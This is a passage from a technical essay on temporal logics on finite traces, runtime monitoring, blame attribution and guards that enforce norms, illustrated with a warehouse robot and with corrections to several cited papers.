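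They credit De Giacomo and colleagues (2021) with the converse theorem, that every safety property expressible in LTL can be expressed by requiring some LTLf formula to hold on every prefix. One way to see this is to write the property in its past form G α, where α tests the record so far. LTLf formulas and past formulas define the same sets of finite traces, so some LTLf formula φ holds on exactly the records that pass the test. Requiring φ on every prefix is then the same as requiring α at every step.

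*LTLf Synthesis Under Environment Specifications for Reachability and Safety Properties* (Aminof, De Giacomo and colleagues, 2023) uses ∀φ for this reading and ∃φ for the requirement that at least one prefix satisfy φ. The ∀φ form expresses exactly the safety properties of LTL, and the ∃φ form exactly the co-safety properties. The clearance norm (¬aisle) W clear is a safety property, so the ∀φ form can express it, although LTL+(G,X) cannot.

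Weinhuber and colleagues show how to translate a Safety-LTL formula directly, which amounts to replacing each X with N and putting ∀ in front. The alarm norm becomes ∀ G(alarm → N stop). With X instead of N, ∀ G(alarm → X stop) would forbid the alarm from ever sounding, because any prefix that ends with an alarm would violate the norm.

Under ∃, strong next (X) is the right choice because the prefix has to contain all the evidence. The formula ∃ F(alarm ∧ X ¬stop) describes a violation and requires a prefix that shows the robot moving after an alarm. With weak next (N) in place of X, a prefix that ends at the alarm would count as proof of a violation.

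### LTLf+ and PPLTL+

Neither ∀φ nor ∃φ can express a norm such as G F delivered, which has no good or bad prefixes. *LTLf+ and PPLTL+* (Aminof, De Giacomo and colleagues, 2025) adds two more ways of quantifying over prefixes. LTLf+ consists of the four forms in the table and their combinations using "and", "or" and "not".

| Form | Prefixes that must satisfy φ | Class | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
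| ∀φ | every one | safety | ∀ G ¬aisle |
| ∃φ | at least one | guarantee | ∃ F delivered |
| ∀∃φ | infinitely many | recurrence | ∀∃ G(request → F delivered) |
| ∃∀φ | all but finitely many | persistence | ∃∀ F(delivered ∧ N false) |

The third example expresses the ordinary duty to deliver after every request, because the inner formula holds on the prefixes without an unanswered request. If ∀ were in front instead, the robot would have to deliver at the same step as each request. The last example requires all but finitely many prefixes to end at the delivery point, which is equivalent to F G delivered.

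The four forms of LTLf+ follow Manna and Pnueli's hierarchy. PPLTL+ has the same forms but applies them to formulas about the past, evaluated at the last step of each prefix. The clearance norm, whose past form is G(aisle → P clear), becomes ∀(aisle → P clear) in PPLTL+. Both logics can express exactly the properties that LTL can.

The position of a quantifier can matter as much as the choice of quantifier. The owner's full requirement is ∃ F delivered ∧ ∀ G ¬aisle. The formula ∃(F delivered ∧ G ¬aisle) is weaker. It only requires one prefix on which the robot has delivered and stayed out of the aisle, so the robot may enter the aisle afterwards.

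LTLf+ is meant to make strategies easier to compute in practice. Computing a strategy usually requires a deterministic automaton, which is notoriously difficult to construct for infinite traces. Automata on finite traces are easier to make deterministic and have a unique smallest form. In the worst case, realizability is 2EXPTIME-complete for both LTLf+ and LTL, while satisfiability and model checking are EXPSPACE-complete for LTLf+ but PSPACE-complete for LTL. Aminof and colleagues expect typical cases to be much easier. For PPLTL+, realizability is only EXPTIME-complete and the other two problems are PSPACE-complete, though some norms need much longer formulas in PPLTL+ than in LTL.

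The 2025 theorem guarantees that every LTL formula has an equivalent in LTLf+ but gives no direct translation. Weinhuber and colleagues published the first direct translation in 2026. It rewrites the LTL formula as a combination of parts from the hierarchy, which can make it exponentially longer, and then translates each part in linear time. The recurrence formula G F p cannot be translated as ∀∃ F p, because after a single p every longer prefix satisfies F p. The translation therefore counts a prefix only if its last step is the first to complete the evidence that begins at some step in the prefix. One occurrence of p then accounts for only one prefix, so infinitely many prefixes require infinitely many occurrences.

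### Violated or merely pending?

While an episode is still running, a monitor can report more than "inconclusive". *Monitoring Constraints and Metaconstraints with Temporal Logics on Finite Traces* (De Giacomo, De Masellis and colleagues, 2020) studies business processes, in which every case eventually closes. Its monitor reports whether the record so far satisfies the norm and whether a continuation could change that. This gives four verdicts, including "temporarily violated", which means that the norm is not yet satisfied but still can be.

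| Norm | Record so far | Verdict | If the episode ends now |
|---|---|---|---|
| G ¬aisle | no step in the aisle | temporarily satisfied | complies |
| G ¬aisle | a step in the aisle | permanently violated | violates |
| F delivered | no delivery | temporarily violated | violates |
| F delivered | a delivery | permanently satisfied | complies |
| G(alarm → X stop) | first alarm at the last step | temporarily violated | violates |
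| G(alarm → N stop) | first alarm at the last step | temporarily satisfied | complies |

The last column assumes that the episode has really ended. A log can also stop because someone interrupted the agent or the recording. Eisner, Fisman and colleagues, in *Reasoning with Temporal Logic on Truncated Paths*, examined this problem in 2003 for simulations of computer hardware, where a test may simply be too short for the circuit to finish its work. (In their notation X! is the strong next and a plain X the weak one, so formulas need checking before anyone copies them from one paper to another.)

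"Reasoning with Temporal Logic on Truncated Paths" distinguishes three ways to judge a truncated trace. The neutral view is ordinary LTLf. In the weak view, a trace satisfies a formula unless something has already gone wrong. In the strong view, it does so only if everything needed has already happened. A trace with no delivery satisfies F delivered only in the weak view. A trace that stays out of the aisle satisfies G ¬aisle in the weak and neutral views but not in the strong one, because the robot might have entered the aisle after the trace was cut off.

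Eisner and colleagues argue that users should not have to rewrite p U q as p W q just to run a simulation. They can keep the formula and change the view. Eisner and colleagues also prove that a trace fails a formula in the weak view exactly when it is an informative prefix in Kupferman and Vardi's sense, meaning that it contains a full explanation of the violation. Under the weak view, an agent therefore never violates a norm because of something that a longer episode could have put right.

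Whoever writes a norm for episodes should therefore state whether an obligation still unmet at the end is a violation or merely pending. The answer may reasonably depend on who or what ended the episode. If the agent can stop whenever it likes, treating unmet obligations as pending lets it avoid them. Under G(alarm → N stop), a robot could avoid standing still by ending its episode as soon as the alarm sounds. If an operator or a step limit cut the episode short, the robot violates the strong version by failing to stop at a step that never took place.

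The choice matters even more for duties without a deadline. If every episode counts as interrupted, no robot ever violates F delivered, so the owner needs either a real end, when the delivery is due, or a fixed number of steps in which to make it. A request that arrives at the last step of a shift could count as pending, but then someone has to carry it over to the next shift, because a monitor that starts each episode with an empty record would lose it.

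## When the surroundings make a violation inevitable

A robot that has just driven onto the one-way ramp will be in the people-only aisle two steps later. An observer with a map can predict this violation of G ¬aisle, but a monitor that reads only labels cannot detect it until the robot enters the aisle.

Alechina and colleagues therefore define good and bad prefixes relative to a transition system M. A history of M is a bad prefix of φ in M if every run of M that begins with it violates φ, and a good prefix of φ in M if every such run satisfies φ. The three histories in the table all have the same trace, which consists of two empty entries.

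| History | G ¬aisle | F delivered |
|---|---|---|
| s0 s0 | undecided | undecided |
| s0 s1 | bad in the system | good in the system |
| s0 s4 | good in the system | good in the system |

After s0 s1, the run can only continue with s2, s3 and then s5 for ever. After s0 s4, the robot can only go to the delivery point and stay there. The labels so far are not enough to determine whether the trace satisfies either norm. If only empty entries follow, the trace satisfies G ¬aisle and violates F delivered, and if "aisle" and then "delivered" follow, it does the reverse.

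With the map, an observer can also prove permanent compliance, which is impossible from labels alone. Over all traces, G ¬aisle has no good prefixes, but in this warehouse the path s0 s4 proves that the robot will never violate the norm. To use the map this way, the observer must also see the robot's position.

### Working backwards from the violation

If the robot has not yet violated G ¬aisle, its current state determines whether it can still avoid doing so. Alechina and colleagues start with the set of violating states, here {s3}, and work backwards. Each round adds every state whose moves all lead to states already in the set.

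1. The first round adds s2, because its only move leads to s3.
2. The second round adds s1, because its only move leads to s2.
3. The third round adds nothing, because a robot at s0 can also wait or take the corridor.

A violation is therefore unavoidable from s1, s2 and s3. In the branching-time logic CTL, these are the states that satisfy AF aisle ("on every continuation, the robot is in the aisle now or later"). If each round instead added every state with at least one move into the set, the result would also include s0, from which a violation is possible but avoidable.

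The algorithm printed in the 2015 paper collects only states whose moves all lead to a violation. For this warehouse it returns {s1, s2} and omits s3, because the robot can drive on from there to the delivery point. The omission is harmless here because the robot can reach s3 only through s2. But if the lower part of the ramp had a second exit, the algorithm would return the empty set, and a guard that blocked only the listed states would let the robot into the aisle. Including the violating states from the start, as AF aisle does, fixes this.

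A list of states also fails to capture some norms with X. One example is G(alarm → X stop) for a robot that can either stop or drive on when the alarm sounds. Alechina and colleagues count a state as violating such a norm if the alarm is on and the robot stops in none of the next states. The alarm state does not count as violating, because the robot can stop. The state that the robot reaches by driving on does not violate the norm by itself either, since the robot may drive there when there is no alarm. But moving from the first state to the second violates the norm.

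The remedy is to work backwards through pairs of system and monitor states, starting from the pairs in which the monitor state is "violated". For an arbitrary LTL norm, one can pair the system with a Büchi automaton for the norm and apply the emptiness test that monitors use.

### Safety and liveness relative to a system

Whether a norm is a safety or a liveness property can also depend on the system. *The Temporal Specification and Verification of Real-Time Systems* (Henzinger, 1991) defines safety and liveness relative to a set L of permitted sequences, and *Sooner Is Safer Than Later* (Henzinger, 1992) develops the idea. For norms, L can be the set of runs of a transition system.

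- φ is a relative safety property of L if every sequence in L that violates φ has a finite beginning all of whose continuations in L violate φ.
- φ is a relative liveness property of L if every finite beginning of a sequence in L has a continuation in L that satisfies φ.

If L contains all traces, these are the ordinary definitions.

Henzinger needed relative safety properties for deadlines measured by a clock. Suppose a robot has to answer a request within ten minutes, and each entry in its record carries a time. If the clock could stop at nine minutes forever, the robot could fail to answer without any finite record proving it. If L contains only sequences in which time keeps advancing, every failure has a finite proof, so the duty is a safety property relative to L.

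Small changes to the warehouse have similar effects.

| Warehouse | F delivered | G ¬aisle |
|---|---|---|
| as described | relative liveness | relative safety |
| no waiting move at s0 | both | relative safety |
| move from s0 to s1 redirected to s0 | relative liveness | both |
| move from s2 to s3 redirected to s2 | neither | both |

Without the waiting move, the robot must leave the loading bay at once, and both routes lead to the delivery point, so F delivered holds on every run. In the last row, the owner has protected the aisle by trapping the robot on the ramp. The prefix s0 s1 is now a bad prefix for F delivered in the system, so the norm is no longer a relative liveness property. It is not a relative safety property either, because a run in which the robot waits forever violates it but has no bad prefix.

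Ultes-Nitsche and Wolper prove in *Checking Properties within Fairness and Behavior Abstractions* (2001) that a norm holds on every run of a system if it is both a relative safety property and a relative liveness property of that system. If some run violated such a norm, relative safety would give the run a bad prefix in the system, but relative liveness rules out such prefixes.

Henzinger proves that removing runs from L never destroys relative safety. An ordinary safety norm such as G ¬aisle is therefore a relative safety property in every system. But removing runs can destroy relative liveness, as in the last row of the table.

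Ultes-Nitsche and Wolper state that deciding relative safety or relative liveness is PSPACE-complete, whether the norm is an LTL formula or a Büchi automaton. Their result for relative liveness of LTL formulas conflicts with Kupferman and Gal Vardi's later proof that recognising ordinary liveness requires exponential memory. Ordinary liveness is relative liveness over all traces, so the relative problem cannot be easier in general.

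#### Assuming that the robot will not wait for ever

Deleting the waiting move is a drastic way to make F delivered true. People who verify programs usually keep such moves and make a fairness assumption, which excludes some infinite runs as unrealistic. Under strong fairness, for example, a move that is available infinitely often must also happen infinitely often. A robot that waits forever could take the corridor at every step but never does, so its run is unfair. *Progress, Justness and Fairness* (2018) explains that some such assumption is necessary because no interesting liveness property holds if every path through a transition system counts as a real run, including paths that stop making progress.

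Ultes-Nitsche and Wolper interpret relative liveness as truth with "the help of some fairness". They prove that if a property is a relative liveness property of a finite system, some implementation with the same behaviours satisfies it on every strongly fair run, though that implementation may need extra memory. For a system that can do a or b at every step, fairness alone does not guarantee that a ever happens twice in a row, because the system can alternate between them. An implementation that remembers its last action can have a separate move for repeating a, and fairness then guarantees that it eventually takes that move.

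A fairness assumption is reasonable if waiting represents a delay caused by a scheduler that the robot does not control, but it begs the question if the robot chooses to wait. In this warehouse, the norm F delivered forbids only waiting forever, so an owner who assumes that the robot will not wait forever has assumed that it will comply.

### When the map is wrong

Alechina and colleagues assume that whoever enforces the norm has a finite transition system describing everything the agents can do. If the real warehouse differs from the map, the verdicts can be wrong in either direction. If the map omits a side exit from the ramp, the observer will report a violation at s1 even though the robot can still leave the ramp. If the map omits a door between the corridor and the aisle, the observer will clear the robot at s4, perhaps switch off the monitor, and miss a later violation.

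Both errors come from moves missing from the map. Extra moves, which exist on the map but not in reality, never cause a wrong verdict. If the map contains all the real runs, and every run on it that begins with a given history violates the norm, then every real run that begins with that history does too. Extra moves can delay the verdict, though, because the observer has to consider continuations that cannot happen. Reading only labels is the extreme case, in which the map allows every move. An observer who is unsure whether a move exists should therefore include it.

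Ultes-Nitsche and Wolper give an example in which extra behaviour hides a fault. A server answers requests with a result if a resource is free and with a rejection if it is locked. The norm is that results keep coming for ever. In a faulty version, nobody can free the resource once it is locked, so locking it is already a bad prefix in the system, while the correct server can always recover. But if a model shows only requests, results and rejections, the two servers look the same and a result always remains possible. They also give a condition under which leaving out such details is harmless. Roughly, after any history, the simplified model must eventually allow only what the real system still allows.

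### Whose move broke the specification?

The warehouse has only one agent, so it is clear who drove onto the ramp. When several agents act, a transition system shows that a violation has become unavoidable but not necessarily who is at fault. *Specifying Agent Strategy Spaces via LTL Synthesis* (Aminof, De Giacomo and colleagues, 2026) addresses this with the "guardrail problem", in which a manager of autonomous agents can observe what the agents do but cannot inspect how they decide, for example because they use machine learning.

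Each agent controls some atomic propositions and chooses their values in every round. A strategy tells an agent what to choose after every possible history. The manager specifies a set of permitted strategies for each agent, using two kinds of expression:

- Enforce(φ) contains the agent's strategies that make φ true whatever the other agents do.
- Enforce(φ, Θ) contains the strategies that make φ true provided that every other agent uses a strategy from the set that Θ assigns to it.

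The sets in Θ can themselves depend on assumptions, so a manager can permit an agent to rely on a second agent, which in turn relies on a third.

A guardrail automaton for an agent reads finite histories and accepts those that no permitted strategy of that agent could have produced. If it accepts a history, the agent has broken its specification. If it accepts no shorter prefix of that history, the agent's last move was the breach. Before that move, at least one permitted strategy fitted everything the agent had done. The agent could have followed that strategy for one more round and stayed within its specification, even if the other agents had moved exactly as they did. The others cannot force an agent into a breach, even when all agents move at the same time, because a permitted strategy includes a reply to whatever they do.

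For example, suppose the robot controls the proposition "ramp", which is true when it enters the ramp, and a supervisor controls "people", which is true when people are in the aisle. The norm φ = G(ramp → XX ¬people) forbids anyone to be in the aisle two steps after the robot enters the ramp. The robot enters the ramp at step 0, and the supervisor lets people into the aisle at step 2.

| Robot's specification | Supervisor's specification | Breach |
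|---|---|---|
| Enforce(φ) | no restriction | robot, step 0 |
| Enforce(φ), assuming that the supervisor enforces φ | Enforce(φ) | supervisor, step 2 |
| Enforce(φ) | Enforce(φ) | robot, step 0, and supervisor, step 2 |

The rows describe the same events and differ only in their specifications. In the first row, the robot has to guarantee the norm by itself, which it can do only by staying off the ramp. Its guardrail automaton accepts the history at step 0, when the robot can no longer give that guarantee. The history is still not a bad prefix in the system, because the supervisor could keep people away and the norm might never be violated.

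Aminof and colleagues describe this as assigning "precise responsibility". It identifies who broke which specification and when, but the blame it assigns is only as fair as the specifications. A manager who gives the supervisor no duties, for example, will never find the supervisor at fault.

#### What a guardrail automaton misses and what it costs

Suppose an agent controls p and has the specification Enforce(F p). After any history, a permitted strategy might still make p true later, so the guardrail automaton accepts nothing. An agent whose strategy never makes p true has broken its specification, but nobody can detect this in finitely many rounds. If another agent controls p instead, no strategy enforces F p, and the automaton accepts even the empty history. The empty history has no last move to blame, and the fault lies with whoever wrote the specification.

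To build a guardrail automaton, Aminof and colleagues construct a deterministic automaton for the infinite traces that permitted strategies can produce, then make the states from which it accepts no trace the accepting states of the guardrail automaton. For a fixed set of agents, the construction takes at most doubly exponential time in the length of the specification. Checking each new round then takes one transition. Deciding whether a given history breaks a specification is 2EXPTIME-complete. The problem remains 2EXPTIME-hard even for the empty history, where it amounts to deciding whether the agent has any permitted strategy. Ordinary LTL realizability is also 2EXPTIME-complete, so nested assumptions do not raise the worst-case complexity.

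### The fatal step or the harmful step?

Whoever writes a specification can stipulate who or what is to blame for a violation, but needs to know where the blame should fall. In the original warehouse, the robot makes the violation unavoidable when it moves from s0 to s1, and commits it when it moves from s2 to s3.

The best argument for blaming the move onto the ramp is that it was the robot's last chance to avoid the violation. According to *From Verification to Causality-based Explications* (2021), several formal accounts hold an agent responsible for an event only if it could have prevented it. A robot at s2 can no longer prevent the violation. De Giacomo, Lorini and colleagues (2024), in *Computational Grounding of Responsibility Attribution and Anticipation in LTLf*, similarly exclude outcomes that were bound to happen, such as the sunrise, from what they call active responsibility.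 Blaming the earlier move is also more practical, because an alarm at s1 gives people two steps to leave the aisle, while an alarm at s3 gives them none.

The argument for waiting until s3 is that the norm forbids the aisle, not the ramp. If the robot breaks down on the ramp, a possibility missing from the map, it never enters the aisle, and an observer who reported a violation at s1 has accused it of something that did not happen. A verdict at s3 depends only on what the robot did. The robot may also not have known that the ramp was one-way, which might excuse it but would not justify blaming it for driving from s2 to s3, when it had no alternative.

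With a single agent, the owner can respect both arguments by separating the date of the violation from the blameworthy act. The violation occurs at s3, and any penalty is due then, but the penalty is for the choice at s0. The early verdict is still useful as a warning, because an occasional error does less harm in a warning than in a fine.

#### When the violation needs two agents

In *Responsibility in Extensive Form Games*, Shi (2023) proves that in a finite game where agents move one at a time, exactly one step by one agent removes the last alternative to the outcome, unless the outcome was certain from the start. Shi argues that this result does not settle whether responsibility belongs with that step.

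One of Shi's examples is executive clemency in Montana. A board either rejects a prisoner's petition or recommends clemency, and after a recommendation the governor decides whether to grant it. If the board recommends clemency and the governor grants it, the governor's decision removes the last possibility that the prisoner stays in prison, but the governor could not have freed the prisoner without the board. Shi holds both responsible in the counterfactual sense, because each could have prevented the release. Neither is responsible for "seeing to it", which requires that an agent was able to guarantee the outcome from the start, kept that ability throughout, and removed the last alternative.

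The robot and the supervisor are in the same position if we treat their two decisions as such a game. The supervisor's decision to admit people makes the violation unavoidable, but it would have been harmless if the robot had stayed off the ramp. Blaming only the agent that took the fatal step would clear the robot of blame, although it could have prevented the violation just as easily. If the supervisor had to admit people before the robot chose its route, the robot would take the fatal step.

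Credit for good outcomes raises the same problem. Shi imagines a doctor who leaves a patient in mortal danger unattended for six days and on the seventh gives a cure that is sure to work. The treatment secures the recovery, but the doctor deserves little praise for it because the patient could have died at any time before then.

De Giacomo and colleagues distinguish agents that have an excuse from those that don't. An agent is passively responsible for an outcome if another strategy would have avoided it, given what the environment did. The responsibility is inexcusable if that other strategy also does at least as well at avoiding the outcome whatever the environment does. In their example, a robot must ensure that a plant gets water exactly once in a day. The robot waters the plant in the morning, and rain falls in the evening. The robot is passively responsible for the failure, since not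 watering would have worked, but it has an excuse because not watering would have failed on a dry day.

The warehouse robot has no such excuse, because the corridor avoids the violation whatever the supervisor does, while the ramp avoids it only if people stay away. The supervisor has no excuse either, because keeping people out would have been safe whichever route the robot took. De Giacomo and colleagues consider inexcusable responsibility their most useful notion, partly because an agent always has some strategy that avoids it. It seems a better basis for blame than timing alone, but it is hard to compute. Deciding whether an agent with a known strategy is inexcusably responsible for the outcome of a given history is 2EXPTIME-complete in the length of the formula for the outcome, whereas the same problem for ordinary passive responsibility is PSPACE-complete.

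#### Violations without a fatal step

Shi's theorem applies to finite games and has no counterpart for a robot that violates F delivered by waiting forever. The robot could still have delivered at every step, so no single act of waiting made the violation unavoidable.

Under a deadline, a single wait can make a violation unavoidable before it occurs. Suppose the robot has to be at the delivery point by step 10. The corridor takes two moves, so the robot must leave the loading bay by step 8. If it waits at step 8, the violation is unavoidable from step 9 and shows in the labels at step 10. The owner can then identify the wait at step 8 as the one that made the violation unavoidable, even though it was no different from the eight waits before it.

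## Preventing violations by restricting the next step

The owner can block the fatal move instead of assigning blame afterwards. Suppose again that the robot has to be at the delivery point by step 10. If a controller closes the ramp from step 7 onwards and forbids waiting at step 8, the robot is never late. Alechina and colleagues call such a controller a guard. It takes the history so far and returns the next states that are still allowed.

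Because a guard can use the whole history, it can treat the same state differently at different times. The robot is in the same loading bay at steps 7 and 8, but the guard forbids waiting only at step 8. Deleting the waiting move from the transition system would forbid waiting at every step.

A guard lets a run through if it allows each move of the run after the history that precedes it. It is deadlock-free if it leaves at least one possible next state after every history that it lets through. Alechina and colleagues define enforcement for deadlock-free guards only:

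- A guard enforces a norm if every run that it lets through complies.
- It enforces the norm perfectly if it also lets every compliant run through.
- It enforces the norm optimally if no other deadlock-free guard enforces the norm and lets through all the same runs and at least one more.

Perfect enforcement is always optimal. The following guards for the warehouse show how the definitions differ.

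| Guard | Runs it lets through | G ¬aisle | F delivered |
|---|---|---|---|
| blocks nothing | all | does not enforce | does not enforce |
| blocks the ramp | waiting for ever, and the corridor after any wait | enforces perfectly | does not enforce |
| blocks waiting | corridor at once, ramp at once | does not enforce | enforces, but not optimally |
| blocks the ramp and waiting | corridor at once | enforces, but not optimally | enforces, but not optimally |

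### Which norms a guard can enforce perfectly

A guard can only stop a run at a particular step, so if it allows every finite prefix of a run, it allows the whole run. If at least one compliant run starts from each initial state, then some guard perfectly enforces a norm exactly when the norm is a safety property relative to the system, which means that every violating run has a bad prefix in the system.

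Suppose first that a guard perfectly enforces the norm, and take any run that violates it. The guard must block some move in this run, and it therefore also blocks every other run that begins with the same history and the same move. Since the guard allows all compliant runs, none of these runs complies, so the history up to and including the blocked move is a bad prefix in the system.

Now suppose the norm is a relative safety property. Let the guard allow a next state s after a history h exactly when at least one compliant run begins with hs.

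1. The guard lets every compliant run through, because each finite beginning of such a run begins a compliant run, namely itself.
2. Every run that it lets through complies. None of the run's finite beginnings is a bad prefix in the system, and a violating run would have one.
3. The guard is deadlock-free. Every history that it lets through begins some compliant run, and the next state of that run is allowed.

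The third step depends on the assumption about initial states. If the robot could also start on the ramp, a deadlock-free guard would have to allow some run from there, and that run would enter the aisle.

F delivered is not a safety property relative to the warehouse, so no guard enforces it perfectly. Waiting forever violates the norm, but it is the limit of compliant runs in which the robot waits longer and longer before taking the corridor. A guard that allows all these delays must allow waiting at every step, so it also lets the robot wait forever. A guard that prevents this must forbid waiting after some number of steps, which also blocks every compliant run with a longer delay.

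No guard enforces F delivered optimally either. However many waits a guard permits, another guard could permit one more and still enforce the norm. The owner has to choose a limit, and the norm gives no reason to prefer one to another.

#### The canonical guard

The guard in the second half of the proof is what Alechina and colleagues call the canonical guard of a norm. They define it by a formula that is meant to say "the norm was true at the first step", and the guard allows a next state if some continuation makes this formula true. (They print the formula as P(Y false ∧ φ), where Y means "at the previous step". By their own definition, "Y false" is never true, so ¬Y true should mark the first step instead.)

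They prove that if the canonical guard does not enforce a norm, no guard enforces it perfectly. The converse also holds if the canonical guard is deadlock-free and the norm has a compliant run. The canonical guard lets every compliant run through, so if it enforces the norm, it does so perfectly. A designer therefore needs to examine only this guard to find out whether perfect enforcement is possible.

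Even when the canonical guard fails, it blocks every run that has a bad prefix in the system. For the owner's full requirement, G ¬aisle ∧ F delivered, it closes the ramp but lets the robot wait in the loading bay indefinitely. In effect, it enforces the safety part of the requirement and leaves the liveness part to the robot.

### Looking a fixed number of steps ahead

The canonical guard has to consider infinite continuations to decide whether a compliant run remains possible. Alechina and colleagues ask how far ahead a guard needs to look. A guard with a window of size W examines finite sequences that consist of the history so far followed by W more states, the first being the proposed next state. It allows that state if at least one of these sequences satisfies the norm.

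For G ¬aisle in the warehouse, the size of the window determines where the robot gets stuck.

| Window | Sequence checked before the robot enters the ramp | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | s0 s1 | The guard allows the ramp and leaves no next state at s2. |
| 2 | s0 s1 s2 | The guard allows the ramp and leaves no next state at s1. |
| 3 | s0 s1 s2 s3 | The guard blocks the ramp and enforces the norm perfectly. |

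With a window of 2, the guard finds no violation in s0 s1 s2 and lets the robot drive onto the ramp. One step later, the guard detects that the second move from there leads into the aisle, but the robot has no other way to go. With a window of 3, the guard detects the aisle while the robot can still choose the corridor. If the ramp had a hundred parts, the guard would need a window of 101.

For a norm of the form G p, a window as large as the number of states is enough. If the robot can make that many moves without entering a forbidden state, it must visit some permitted state twice, and it can repeat the loop between the two visits forever. Alechina and colleagues show that every other safety norm also has a window that is large enough, and that a program can compute its size. They also describe systems in which a window of 1 is enough for G p, because the agent can always stay where it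 is.

The result for other safety norms needs a correction when the norm contains X. According to the paper, formulas on a window have the same meaning as in LTL on finite traces, where X is the strong next. Suppose the alarm sounds at every step and the robot always stands still, which complies with G(alarm → X stop). Every window ends with an alarm and no next step, so the formula is false on every window and the guard blocks everything. Replacing X with the weak next N when checking the window fixes this.

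Alechina and colleagues call their reading of finite sequences pessimistic, because a guard should allow a move only if the norm is definitely true. This description fits F delivered, which is true only if the delivery occurs within the window, but not G ¬aisle. G ¬aisle is true on a window that ends just before the robot enters the aisle, so a guard with a short window allows the robot onto the ramp.

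#### A list of forbidden states

The designer can also compute in advance that a violation is unavoidable from s1, s2 and s3. The guard then only needs to block moves into these states, so at run time it checks one step ahead, however long the ramp is.

Alechina and colleagues claim this for all state-based safety norms (G ψ, where ψ contains no temporal operator except X). If ψ contains X, the list has to consist of pairs of system and monitor states, as in the backward search described earlier. With such pairs, one step of lookahead is enough for any LTL safety norm, but the list can be very large because the monitor can have doubly exponentially many states.

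#### How hard it is to check a guard

The paper's complexity results concern guards defined by temporal formulas, which may refer to the past and the future.

| Question | Result |
|---|---|
| Is a given guard deadlock-free? | in 2EXPTIME; in PSPACE if the guard's formula has at most one temporal operator and it refers to the past; in P if the formula is a condition on one state |
| Does a given deadlock-free guard enforce a given LTL norm? | PSPACE-hard and in 2EXPTIME |
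| Does some window let the canonical guard perfectly enforce a given safety norm? | always, and the size is computable |
| Is a window of size k large enough for a given state-based safety norm? | in P |
| How much lookahead does a state-based safety norm need if the designer computes a list first? | one step |

For state-based norms, the algorithm for the smallest window takes time proportional to the number of states times the number of moves. Constructing a guard from such a norm is therefore much easier than checking a guard that someone else has written. Alechina and colleagues draw the same conclusion and look for guards whose correctness follows from how the designer builds them.

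### Why a larger window can fail for F delivered

For safety norms, a larger window is never worse. Alechina and colleagues seem to assume the same of norms in LTL+(F,U). In Proposition 12, they state that the canonical guard enforces such a norm, though not perfectly, if the window equals the smallest number of moves in which the agent can fulfil the norm. If this number differs between initial states, the largest counts. They add that one may instead use an upper bound, the length of the formula times the number of states. For formulas like F p, the bound is the number of states.

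The paper contains no worked example of such a window, so the following results come from applying its Definitions 13 to 15 to the warehouse by hand, for the norm F delivered.

| Window | Next states allowed from s0 | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | none | The robot is stuck from the start. |
| 2 | s4 | The robot must take the corridor at once, so the guard enforces the norm. |
| 3 | s0, s4 | The robot may wait for ever, so the guard does not enforce the norm. |
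| 4 or more | s0, s1, s4 | The robot may wait for ever, so the guard does not enforce the norm. |

With window 3, the guard checks at step 0 whether the robot can deliver by step 3. The robot could wait once and then take the corridor, so the guard allows it to wait. At step 1 the window extends to step 4, and the robot could again wait once and still deliver in time. Each wait moves the end of the window one step later, so the guard never forbids the next wait.

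The robot needs at least two moves to deliver, so the window recommended in Proposition 12 is 2, which works. The upper bound is 6, the number of states, but a guard with window 6 lets the robot wait forever. The remark that the upper bound can be used is therefore wrong under the paper's own definitions.

Even the smallest window can fail. Suppose the robot can also wait in the corridor. It still needs at least two moves to deliver, and window 2 still sends it into the corridor at once. But the delivery point is then only one move away, so the guard always allows one more wait. Window 1 leaves the robot stuck in the loading bay, as before. No window therefore enforces the norm, and Proposition 12 is false in this warehouse.

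The remedy is to keep the end of the window fixed. The guard then allows a next state only if the robot can still deliver by step N, counted from the start. In the original warehouse, any N of at least 2 works. With N = 6, the robot can wait up to four steps before it takes the corridor.

Another remedy is to require progress. Schmuck, Moor and Majumdar (2019), in *On the relation between reactive synthesis and supervisory control of non-terminating processes*, describe controllers that rank the states and, until the system reaches a goal state, allow only those avoidable moves that lower the rank. If the rank is the distance to the delivery point, the robot has to leave the loading bay for the corridor and cannot wait in the corridor either. A designer who finds this too strict can let the robot move freely at first and apply the rule later, provided the robot can't do anything irreparable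 in the meantime.

### Stopping, editing and moves that nobody can block

Computer security has its own theory of enforcement, with different assumptions about the enforcer's information and powers. Fred Schneider, who had helped to define safety and liveness, started it in 2000 with *Enforceable Security Policies*, which considers mechanisms that monitor a program and terminate it when it is about to break a rule. These mechanisms observe only the steps so far and have no model of what the program could do next.

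A security automaton describes such a mechanism. It reads each step the program is about to take, and if it has no transition for that step, the mechanism stops the program. Schneider's first example forbids sending messages after reading a file. It needs two states, one for before the program first reads a file and one for afterwards, and the second has no transition for "send".

For G ¬aisle, a security automaton would let the robot drive down the ramp and then switch the robot off at s2, just before the aisle. A guard with window 1 does the same. Alechina and colleagues count this as a deadlock, but Schneider counts it as a success because a stopped run is a legitimate finite run and this one contains no violation. Stopping a program before it sends a message is usually harmless, but a stopped robot that blocks a ramp may itself be a hazard.

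Schneider proved that mechanisms of this kind can enforce only safety properties. In one example, a seller has taken a customer's money. The mechanism can block every action except providing the service, but the seller can still do nothing.

#### Holding actions back

Edit automata can stop a program, suppress its actions and insert others. Ligatti, Bauer and Walker, in *Enforcing Non-safety Security Policies with Program Monitors* (2005), require such a mechanism to be sound, meaning that its output always obeys the policy, and transparent, meaning that it does not change the effect of runs that already obey. Together these conditions serve as the standard for perfect enforcement.

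Under these conditions, edit automata can enforce some liveness properties, such as the rule that a program which does anything must eventually perform an audit. The automaton holds back all the program's actions while making them appear to have been carried out. Once the program performs the audit, the automaton releases everything. If the program never performs the audit, none of its actions take effect, and an empty run satisfies the rule.

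The method works for properties that Ligatti and colleagues call infinite renewal properties. An infinite run has such a property exactly when infinitely many of its finite prefixes do, so a compliant run keeps reaching points at which the automaton can release what it has held back. A program's duty to close every file it opens is not an infinite renewal property. The program might open files 1 and 2, close 1, open 3, close 2, open 4, and so on. It eventually closes every file, but after the first step some file is always open, so the automaton could never release anything.

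Holding actions back is of little use for a delivery robot, because a monitor cannot pretend to move it and carry out the moves later. Ligatti and colleagues acknowledge the same problem with email, where a monitor cannot pretend to send a message, wait for the reply and then decide whether the message should have gone out. *Runtime Enforcement With Partial Control* (2015) relates what a monitor can enforce to the actions it can suppress, insert or delay. *What Can Be Enforced?* (2026) extends this work to AI agents that use software tools, where blocking one action can change what the agent proposes next.

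#### Moves outside the guard's control

The guards of Alechina and colleagues can block any move. In supervisory control theory, which dates from the 1980s, a supervisor, like a guard, maps each history to the events that may happen next, but it must always allow uncontrollable events.

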